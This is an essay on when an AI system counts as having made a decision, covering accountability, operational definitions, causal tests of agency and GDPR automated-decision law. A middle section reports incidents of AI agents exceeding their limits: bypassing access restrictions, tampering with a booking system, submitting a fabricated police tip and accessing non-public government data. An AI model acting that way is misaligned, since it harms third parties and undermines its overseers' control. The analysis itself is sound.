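# When an AI System Counts as Having Made a Decision: Definitions and Measures for Assigning Responsibility

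## What the question is and why accountability depends on it

Companies and public bodies now let AI systems do things that used to need an employee's approval, such as refusing a loan or paying out a refund. When one of these actions turns out badly, someone has to answer for it, and the argument over who often begins with whether the system made a decision or only carried out one that a person had already made. Data-protection law, liability law, weapons policy and AI evaluation draw this line in different places.

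A hypothetical case, lightly adapted from the vendor press release *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* (Treescape Technologies, 2026), shows the difficulty. A retailer puts an AI agent (an AI system with tools that let it act, here a link to the payment system) in charge of complaints, with the goal "Resolve customer complaints quickly." When a customer complains about a purchase, the agent reads the complaint, interprets the returns policy, refunds the money and closes the case within seconds, and no employee reviews it. The finance department later finds that company policy forbade the refund because the purchase fell outside the refund window and the customer never returned the item.

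If asked who decided to pay, the retailer can point out that no employee chose to refund this customer. A critic can reply that the manager chose when approving an agent with that goal and access to money. A decision is the selection of one course of action when at least one other was open, with an effect outside the system. Execution is carrying out a course of action that someone else has already selected. Discretion is the range of choices that an instruction leaves open to whoever carries it out. The retailer's instruction left the agent considerable discretion. As Treescape Technologies points out, "resolving" a complaint could mean explaining the policy, offering a replacement or issuing a refund. By these definitions, the agent made a decision, and the manager had made an earlier, larger one by approving the agent.

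The agent's behaviour is realistic enough. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 complaint scenarios from real exchanges between customers and brands on X. They had seven language models handle complaints from simulated customers, who revealed their circumstances gradually. The models often offered compensation before understanding the complaint, and they did substantially better when they had the customer's full story from the start. In the airline scenarios, Qwen3-32B offered, on average, nearly four times as much goodwill money as Llama 3.3 70B. These were offers in a simulation, and some of the models are two years old. Still, if the size of a payout depends on which model the company installed, it is hard to say that a person had already chosen the amount.

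### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Suppose everyone agreed that the agent made the decision. That would not settle who answers for it.

"Accountability" can loosely mean good behaviour by powerful institutions, but a narrower sense is more useful here. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European governance, Mark Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from fines and disciplinary measures to bad publicity. The forum need not impose any, but for Bovens they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Transparency falls short of accountability for the same reason. A retailer that published all its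 agent's logs would not yet owe an explanation to anyone in particular.

A forum judges conduct, so it has to work out whose conduct it is looking at. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites Olsen (2015), for whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as judging and sanctioning. This is where the question of who decided comes in, and the refund case is already awkward. One person configured the agent, a team connected it to the payment system, and a manager approved its use. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands and describes four ways in which a forum can deal with it:

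- hold the organisation to account as a single body;
- start with the person at the top, and leave that person to call subordinates to account;
- pick any member and make that member answer for the whole;
- judge each individual on what that individual contributed.

He finds it far more morally adequate to judge individuals by their own contribution than to make the boss or any one member answer for everyone. Holding the organisation to account has the practical advantage that the forum does not need to find out which employee did what.

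The agent itself is not on the list. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's definition to AI and notes that an AI system cannot fill the actor's role because nobody can sue it, punish it or make it feel remorse. The paper also argues that some arrangements leave no person who could fill the role either, a claim discussed in a separate literature.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit, and people usually tie it to what someone knew and whether they could have acted differently. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. In the refund case, accountability, moral responsibility and liability can fall on three different parties. Suppose the retailer sells goods for small suppliers and took this refund out of a supplier's account. The company probably owes the supplier that money, which is liability. The manager who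 approved the agent has to explain the loss to the finance director and may face consequences for it, which is accountability. But if the manager acted sensibly on the word of an engineer who knew that the payment system never checked the refund window and kept quiet, the engineer deserves most of the blame, which is moral responsibility.

Small changes in the facts can change who is to blame. If the record showing that the item never came back was in a database the agent could not read, the people who chose what the agent could see have more to explain than the people who wrote its goal. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) examines failures of this kind, in which an action is valid, approved by the user and apparently appropriate, but breaks the organisation's policy because the agent cannot see the relevant facts.

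Some officials think the question about the system is a distraction. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, treats agents as tools and regards humanlike language about them as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Courts, regulators and insurers are moving the same way by making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Ferguson reasons that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That reasoning holds when someone gave the instruction, but in the refund case nobody told the agent to refund that purchase.

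New York City met the same problem with MyCity, a chatbot it launched in 2024 to advise businesses. Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the chatbot told owners they could legally take a cut of workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would still hold the city responsible for it, much as an owner is responsible for a dog. Their scheme sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held to account for them, and does not consider whether the system decided anything.

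People can be held accountable for decisions they did not make, and apparently they often are. In a survey by IBM (2026), which sells AI systems to businesses, two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. This may be fair, since ministers also answer for departments they do not fully control. A manager may therefore have to answer for a decision that an AI system made.

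### Automation, autonomy and tool calls

Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person. Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without human involvement. People confuse the two because both take employees out of the work. A simple script that refunds every order returned within 30 days can run overnight with nobody watching, so the task is fully automated. But the script makes no choices, because whoever wrote the 30-day rule settled every case in advance. The retailer's agent does the same job, but it also has to work out what the complaint is about, which rule applies and what would resolve it.

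Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar contrast between older AI systems, which are passive tools for strictly defined tasks, and agentic ones, which pursue open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention. The contrast is a little too sharp, because a company can give the same agent more or less autonomy. How it does so is easiest to see from the way an agent works. An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a single use of a tool. Typically, a language model writes a structured request, such as the name of a refund function with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the request and returns a result, which the model reads before taking the next step.

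A company can restrict these calls tightly. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets out eight rules for a retail refund agent. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before it moves any money. It must refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, and escalate the case if the customer does not qualify. An agent that kept to these rules would have almost no discretion over money, while one told only to "Resolve customer complaints quickly" would have plenty, even though both could run on the same language model. But Treescape Technologies points out that a spending limit in the agent's instructions offers little protection if the payment system lets the agent exceed it.

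Standard labels describe the role people play in these actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, so a refund waits in a queue until an employee releases it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the agent and can stop it, but payments go through unless that person steps in, and there is little time to do so when the agent closes a case in seconds. With humans out of the loop, nobody approves the action or watches in time to prevent it. The retailer's arrangement was of this last kind, even though the finance department checked later, because the money had already gone by then.

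Labels such as "human in the loop" describe a person's position in the process but not the quality of their review. An employee who sees only an amount and a green button is formally in the loop, but meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

### What a definition has to do

Two people can read the same log of the refund and disagree about whether the agent decided, because they mean different things by "decided". An operational definition tries to prevent this by specifying what to observe or measure to tell whether a term applies.

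*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) shows how a definition can affect who is held responsible. It separates conceptual definitions, which describe the nature of a thing, from operational ones, which a regulator can apply. Under its operational definitions, an AI model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and an AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction matters because laws such as the EU's AI Act give different duties to model providers and system providers. In China, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It faulted the system's developer because components around the model had elicited the content. A court that drew the boundary between model and system elsewhere might have held a different company responsible.

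One possible definition is that an AI system made a decision whenever no person approved its action before it took effect. Any such definition must meet two requirements.

One is validity, which means that the definition tracks what matters. The candidate definition gives the expected answer for the refund agent, but it gives the same answer for the overnight script, which had nothing to choose. Measures of agent behaviour can fail in the same way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a test in which an airline's agent dealt with a customer in a family emergency whose basic economy ticket could not be cancelled under airline policy. The agent offered to cancel it anyway and to add a $100 travel certificate. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before the agent made the tool call. Because the booking was still in the database, as policy required, the benchmark awarded full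 marks even though the agent had offered a cancellation that policy ruled out.

The definition must also be reliable, meaning that different assessors should reach the same verdict. This is often easiest to achieve by defining something less interesting. The candidate definition does well because two auditors with the same approval log would rarely disagree. They would disagree constantly about whether "the system used real judgement", although that wording is perhaps closer to what people care about.

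Even fairly concrete questions leave some disagreement. Wu and Gong had labels for whether each of their test cases involved a policy violation, but changed 32 of them (5.3%) after reviewing all 600 records of what the agents had actually done. There is no reason to expect more agreement on a vaguer question, such as whether the agent decided. Ng and colleagues used GPT-5 to score their conversations, and sensibly compared its scores with human ratings and its rankings with those of three other models. Nguyen and colleagues offer auditors 20 questions for checking whether anyone can be held to account for an AI system, and they found 17 of the 20 warning conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. When they developed the questions from interviews, they settled differences by discussion and didn't calculate agreement because, they said, their categories were still changing. That is reasonable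 for exploratory work, but an auditor who adopts the questions should test whether a colleague gets the same answers.

How valid and reliable a definition needs to be depends on what it is used for. Some definitions trigger a duty, such as giving notice, a review or an appeal. For example, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses in California must try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back. A company has to know in advance whether such a rule covers it, so the trigger should be simple. The trigger can also err on the side of covering too many cases, because wrongly including one leads only to an unnecessary phone call.

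Allocating blame or cost is a different task, done after the event and for one case. A mistake means the wrong person pays or loses a job. The task depends on who knew what and who could have prevented the harm, which takes time to establish.

Researchers measuring behaviour need a definition they can apply identically to thousands of runs, often by software. Ng and colleagues had a language model extract the goodwill amount from each conversation. A few random misreadings would barely change the averages, but a court considering a single refund can't rely on averaging to offset an error.

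A definition that works well for one of these purposes may therefore fail for another. "No person approved it first" would make a decent trigger for a customer's right to a human review. The retailer could also use it to count how many refunds go out unchecked, though the count would include the script's refunds as well as the agent's. But it is close to useless for assigning blame. It attributes the decision to the agent, which cannot pay or explain, and gives no basis for choosing between the manager and the engineer. If an employee had approved this refund while approving one every few seconds all morning, the agent would have decided nothing under the same definition, and the employee would look like the person to blame.

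## The difference between deciding and executing

A definition based on prior approval cannot tell the refund agent from the overnight script, because approval is a fact about the employee. Four other definitions depend on the system or on its instructions. Under them, a system decided if:

- it selected among options (alternatives);
- its instruction left the choice open (discretion);
- the person who gave the instruction could not have foreseen the act (unpredictability);
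- it would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently (adaptation).

Most people would say that a thermostat and a cash machine only execute, and that a chess program and the refund agent decide. A definition may depart from these intuitions, but it needs a good reason to. Taken at face value, the four definitions give these verdicts on whether each system decides:

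| System | Alternatives | Discretion | Unpredictability | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cash machine | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it can take in new rules |
| Refund agent | Yes | Yes | Partly | Arguably |

### Alternatives

In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) describe decision-making in AI research as evaluating options, predicting outcomes and selecting a course of action that is at least satisfactory. They contrast this with simple automation, which follows fixed rules. They also interpret the European, American and Canadian definitions of AI as agreeing that AI makes decisions. This reads too much into the definitions, because the quoted passages list decisions as one possible output alongside predictions and recommendations, and don't explain what a decision is.

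It is hard to say when an option was open. On a loose reading, a thermostat can turn the heater on or off and a cash machine can pay or refuse, so anything with a switch makes decisions. On a strict reading, an option is open only if nothing had settled the outcome beforehand, which excludes too much. A chess program without randomness plays the same move every time it meets the same position under the same conditions, so in a sense its code settled the move before the game began. Under the strict reading, the program would therefore never decide on a move, even though comparing moves is nearly all it does.

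Constant and colleagues' description suggests an intermediate definition, in which a system decides only if it compares the options itself. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game, and a program that looks ahead works out where they lead before playing one. The thermostat and the cash machine only check a number against a limit. But some neural networks play good chess without looking ahead, and it would be odd to call the same move in the same position a decision only when the program had searched for it. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a language model compared options, because the text it writes before acting may not reflect what produced the action.

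A more workable definition of an open option ignores the system's computation. An option was open if the system could have taken it with the tools it had and no person had already decided what should happen in cases of that kind. An auditor can check both conditions from records, but the check depends on what people told the system to do.

### Discretion

The engineer who wired a thermostat and the person who set it to 20 degrees have together decided what it does at 18. A cash machine that refuses a customer with an empty account is also executing a rule, which the bank chose. But when someone tells a chess program to win, nobody has chosen any of its moves. German writing on data-protection law draws a similar distinction between deciding and mechanically applying a rule.

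Discretion comes in degrees, and a user who sets a goal without specifying a method delegates more than one who specifies both. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber-security agency, describes a real case in which an AI assistant tampered with a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed (ASD, 2026). It also took another customer off a waiting list. The user got the booking but had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse the removal. The assistant filled a gap in its instructions, but the same conduct would have broken them if the user had told it to use the ordinary booking page and give up when a class was full.

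To apply this definition, an assessor has to say whose instruction counts. If a customer with an empty account asks a cash machine for £50 and it refuses, the machine seems to have had a choice when judged by the customer's request, but the bank's rule left it none. A chess program's code is also a kind of instruction, and it leaves nothing open. The sensible reference point is probably the most specific instruction that any person gave about cases of that kind. The bank gave one about empty accounts, but the chess programmer gave none about the position the program faces.

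The definition still wrongly includes some systems. Suppose a buyer sets a random number generator to pick one of three suppliers. The instruction leaves the choice open and the generator settles it, but few people would say the generator decided who got the contract.

The cases this definition wrongly excludes are a more serious problem. If the retailer had told its agent never to refund a purchase after 30 days, and the agent had done so anyway, the agent would have had no discretion over the refund, so under this definition it would not have decided to pay. But it would not have been executing anyone's decision either, because the only decision a person had made was to refuse. Discretion is a good way to sort systems before they start work, since a company can compare the instruction with the tools it is handing over, but it fails for agents that disobey.

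### Unpredictability

People often say that a system "decided" when it surprised them. Anyone can predict what a thermostat set to 20 degrees will do at 18, and the bank knows when its machine will refuse. The developer of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. The refund agent falls in between, because the manager could foresee that it would refund some purchases, but not that it would refund this one.

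The definition counts breakdowns as decisions, because they are unpredictable too. A thermostat with a loose wire may come on at random without having decided anything. The definition also leaves out easy choices. When a chess program can give checkmate in one move, any club player can predict the move, but the program selects it the same way it selects every other move.

A worse problem is that whether the agent counts as deciding depends on what the observer knows. Once a company has watched its agent overpay a few times, it can foresee the next overpayment, so the agent would no longer count as deciding, even though it is doing the same thing. A company that never tested its agent could say that the agent decided everything. The words "could not have foreseen" are meant to rule out that excuse, but applying them requires judging how much testing the company should have done. That is a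 question about blame, and foreseeability belongs there, as evidence of what people knew or should have found out.

### Adaptation and the causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. In the paper's examples, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

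The test separates what happens on one occasion from the rule behind it. In the example used to illustrate it, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The three variables are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, which is the rule or probability that governs it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for where to go.

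1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether the mouse's rule changes. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns of this over repeated trials starts going left.
2. Check that the mouse changed because of the consequences. The experimenter disconnects the choice from its effects, for example by putting the mouse in a random square whatever it does, and moves the cheese again. The mouse now has no reason to change its rule. If the rule changed anyway, something other than the consequences would be driving it.
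3. Find out which consequence matters for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. It does respond to changes in where the cheese is, even though nothing further depends on the cheese.
4. Label the variables. Going left or right is a decision, because its rule responded to the consequences, and getting the cheese is the goal.

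For the thermostat, the candidate decision is switching the heater on or off, and the rule is "on below 20 degrees, off above". Reacting to the temperature does not count as adapting, because the rule stays the same. Kenton and colleagues suppose that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. The rule did not change when the heater's effect changed, so the switching is not a decision.

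However, if the designers had known that the device would cool, they would probably have given the thermostat the opposite rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. This helps with accountability because the test traces the choice that the thermostat executes back to the designers who made it.

The same approach works less well for systems that learned their rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for acting. Engineers usually freeze the policy when training ends, so Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as an agent, but in general not the trained policy. A chess network trained this way would stop being a decider once its engineers froze it, whereas a program that plans from a list of rules could still adapt if someone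 edited the list. This excludes too much, because no engineer chose the network's moves the way an engineer chose the thermostat's rule. But counting the creation process would include the cash machine and the umbrella, because the bank and the umbrella's designer would have made them differently in a different world.

The refund agent also runs on a frozen model, but anyone can tell it in plain words that its actions have new consequences. The retailer could tell it that refunds now come out of a small supplier's account and see whether it grants them less readily. Kenton and colleagues observe that humans are easy to inform in the same way. It is less clear whether the agent's rule has changed. The rule has not changed if the notice is just another input, like the temperature, but it has if the notice sets the rule that the agent follows from then on.

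*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a general objection of this sort, using an example with the same causal structure as the mouse example. Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in it only if the modeller draws the mechanisms as separate variables, even though the model is essentially the same either way. So two auditors could run the test on the same refund agent and disagree. The proof that the method finds exactly the right decisions also assumes, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change. A real agent might fail to adapt because it is incompetent or did not believe the notice.

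Still, adaptation helps distinguish a choice from a malfunction, which the other definitions cannot do. Neither a loose wire nor a random number generator changes how it behaves in response to the consequences.

### The intentional stance

Kenton and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. Dennett's own approach, the intentional stance, is a strategy for prediction. An observer attributes beliefs and goals to a thing and predicts that it will do what would be rational given them. If the predictions succeed, the observer is entitled to call the thing a decider without finding anything inside it that resembles deliberation.

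For a thermostat, the strategy works but adds little. An observer who supposes that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and someone with the wiring diagram will both predict that the heater comes on at 18. If the heater is then turned into a cooler, only the person with the wiring diagram will still predict correctly. A cash machine's refusals are equally easy to predict from the bank's rules. But nobody can work through a chess program's calculations by hand, whereas a player who assumes that it is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Someone who has never seen the refund agent's code can likewise predict that it will try to get complaints closed.

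For Dennett, a system decides when people can predict its behavior by thinking about its goals. This is nearly the opposite of the unpredictability definition, which requires that people cannot foresee what the system will do. The chess program meets both definitions, since a weaker player cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns Dennett's idea into a scale, with no sharp line between agents and everything else. It measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a particular goal. A scale seems to fit the cases better than a yes-or-no answer, but a rule that triggers a legal duty would still need a cut-off.

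A rock that fits a pipe perfectly behaves just as something trying to block the pipe would. This is a problem for approaches that look only at a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues raise it against a relative of Dennett's view, which counts a system as an agent if citing an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. To rule out the rock, we have to ask what would have happened with a different pipe.

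The intentional stance has limited use in assigning responsibility. A manager may forecast next month's refunds by treating the agent as if it wants to close complaints. But treating the agent this way is not evidence of who decided the refund policy, and it does not relieve anyone of responsibility.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

When an agent goes further than anyone asked, it may have chosen to, it may have set out to do one thing and done another (an error in execution), or it may have followed a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. Several incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to tell these cases apart.

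Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or bypassed limits on their access to data and tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little real-world harm.

One of them was a false police tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who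 matched the description, though the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Nobody had passed it on to investigators.

This does not look like an error in execution. The text suited the form, and sending it completed the kind of task Anthropic had asked for. The instructions were vague. Anthropic had forbidden logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any "destructive" submission, but, as Bot Mutiny notes, it had not ruled out submitting forms. A model asked to perform tasks on webpages will eventually fill in forms, so submitting some form was a fair reading of the instructions.

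The invented sighting is harder to excuse. It is debatable whether a false lead in a murder case counts as "destructive", but nobody had told the model to make one up. It could have thought of another task for that page or left the form unsent. The model is best described as having made a choice that Anthropic had left open. The unpredictability definition gives no stable answer, because Anthropic could hardly have foreseen this particular tip but could have foreseen that a model visiting random webpages would eventually submit something that mattered.

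Fortune also mentions an incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If the instructions told it to stop there, vague instructions can't explain what it did. The model may have gone ahead knowingly, or it may not have realised that its next click would send the form. What it wrote just before the click would be some evidence of which happened, but rerunning the case with different stakes would be better evidence. A model that misread the button would press it whatever the form was for, whereas one that went ahead knowingly might stop if it learned that the form would trigger an investigation.

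In its assessment of some earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then reran it. The model still took offensive actions, which suggests that the risk of real harm had little influence on what it did. This result does not show that the conduct was accidental, because the model may have been responding to a different consequence, such as whether it solved the exercise.

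Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude could have stopped, so these behaviours were decisions under the alternatives definition, but not under the discretion definition, at least where the restriction was clear. This is a strong reason not to rely on discretion alone.

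In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a broader health research task accessed public and non-public data on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to officials cited in Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Descriptions of the incident imply different kinds of act. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, writes that the agent "hacked" the portal, which suggests a deliberate break-in. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites in ways they were "not authorised" to. About a week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that they had done so in ways they were "not directed to", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*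 (2026).

"Not directed to" is the weaker admission. An agent with a broad research goal does hardly anything that someone specifically directed it to do, and reading the portal's public files would probably have been undirected too. "Not authorised" means that the agent crossed a limit. A vague research brief can explain why the agent went to the portal, but it can't explain away the non-public files, because OpenAI had no power to open the Australian government's data to anyone. (What the law makes of an agent that exceeds its authority is a separate matter.)

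Whether the agent chose to cross the limit depends on what it encountered. If it found a way past a barrier, it chose to do that when it could have reported that the data was unavailable. If the portal provided the files with no sign that they were restricted, the agent still selected them, but by mistake, as a researcher might read a confidential report left on a public shelf.

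## When data-protection law says a decision was automated

Data-protection law has dealt with automated decisions since a French statute of 1978. Its rules mostly depend on how much a person was involved in the outcome, rather than on whether the software chose anything. The best-known rule of this kind, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone.

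The duties fall on the controller, which is whoever determines why and how to process the personal data, and never on the software. If a bank lets software refuse loans, the bank has still refused them. Classifying the refusal as automated describes how the bank reached it and gives the applicant extra rights against the bank.

### The elements of Article 22

The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

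- there is a decision;
- it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as reliability or performance at work);
- it has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

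The GDPR does not define "decision". On one reading, even applying a simple if-then rule can count as a decision, because the text requires only that the processing is automated and the result matters. A lender's script that refuses everyone earning under €20,000 would qualify. The phrase "including profiling" supports this reading, since it implies that some automated decisions involve no profiling. EU data-protection authorities took the same view in their 2018 guidelines, which give speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example.

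Some German commentators disagree, and would exclude mechanical rule-following, such as a cash machine refusing a withdrawal. They can point to recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which describes the decisions as "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced had this requirement in the article itself. Lawmakers may have moved it to the preamble because they no longer required it, or because they took it for granted.

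The broader reading seems like better policy to me, because a crude rule can harm an applicant as much as a sophisticated model can and is probably worse at detecting unusual cases.

 It does mean that an "automated decision" in data-protection law can be pure execution, as it is with the €20,000 rule.

On this reading, a recommendation does not count as an automated decision, however sophisticated the system that produced it. If a neural network weighs 500 variables and suggests refusing a loan, and a loan officer considers the suggestion alongside other evidence, the officer decides and Article 22 does not apply. Article 22 does apply to a two-line script that acts alone. This reverses the usual intuition about which system really decides, but it suits a law concerned with people who cannot get a human being to look at their case.

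The effects condition excludes trivial decisions. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions that meet it. The retailer's refund agent issued the refund without human review, so the decision was solely automated, but a modest payment in the customer's favour probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough to meet the condition. Closing the account of someone who sells through the retailer for a living probably would meet it.

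### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies credit scores to lenders and other businesses. A score is the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates it by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

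OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

SCHUFA's argument is reasonable. The company could neither grant nor refuse the loan, and a probability is not a course of action. On that view, the lender made the decision, either when it refused OQ or when it chose how to treat low scores.

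The Wiesbaden court worried that if only the lender made the decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation that nobody was both obliged and able to give. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score. The lender might have to, but it could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the EU agreed in December 2023 and went through the three conditions:

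1. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score, since it covers many kinds of act that may affect a person.
2. The processing was solely automated, because SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the question referred to the Court described it as automated.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant. According to the Wiesbaden court's findings, when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

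The score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, companies might get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

This treats the agency's calculation of the score as the decision, rather than the lender's refusal. A loan officer's involvement would normally help determine whether the decision was solely automated. But if the score is the decision, the officer acts only after it has been made, and the officer's actions matter only as evidence of how much the score affects people.

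The judgment helped applicants in OQ's position because they could now demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had one. The other rights are harder to use against SCHUFA, which can correct a score but can't grant the loan to an applicant who contests the "decision". The judgment also does not clear the lender, whose own refusal may be a separate automated decision if nobody there really considered the application.

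SCHUFA's scoring also needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

### What "draws strongly" leaves unmeasured

The Court took the phrase "draws strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question and set no threshold for it. The closest the judgment comes to a number is "almost all cases". Elsewhere it refers to a score that plays a "determining role", which sounds stricter than "draws strongly".

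That number would measure how often the outcome agrees with the score, not how much the score influences the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of every 100 applicants with low scores. It then processes the same 100 applications with the scores hidden and refuses 90 because the applicants' payslips show that they can't afford the loan. The bank follows the score 96% of the time, but the score may have changed only six outcomes. Auditors could therefore disagree about whether the bank drew strongly on the score, depending on which of these figures they used.

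The answer also depends on which applications the auditor counts. Say the bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have low scores. It refuses 96 of those and 300 of the other 900. People with low scores make up less than a quarter of the 396 refused applicants, so the bank could present the score as a minor factor. The Court's reasoning suggests that the auditor should look at the 100 people with low scores, since they are the ones the score harms.

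The agency also does not see what its customers do with the score. If it sends the same score to two banks, it could have made a decision about the applicant in one case and only supplied information in the other, depending on how heavily each bank relies on it. The agency could ask its customers to promise not to rely too heavily on its scores, but a promise is poor evidence of what loan officers do when they are busy.

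### When a person's involvement counts

When the decision at issue is the lender's or employer's own, the dispute is usually over whether it was based "solely" on automated processing. The 2018 guidelines warn that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts in Amsterdam applied this kind of test to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers, most of them from the UK, sued the companies with support from a drivers' union. Some had lost access to Uber's app after the company's software flagged signs of fraud.

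Uber said that people decided whether to deactivate drivers. By its account, staff on a specialist risk team investigated the software's alerts, and two of them had to agree before a driver was deactivated. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and held that the deactivations were not solely automated. It held that some of Ola's deductions from drivers' pay were solely automated, because the company's system imposed them for invalid trips without human intervention.

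In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on Uber's deactivations. It found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and they worked remotely from Kraków without hearing from the drivers first. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores to allocate work.

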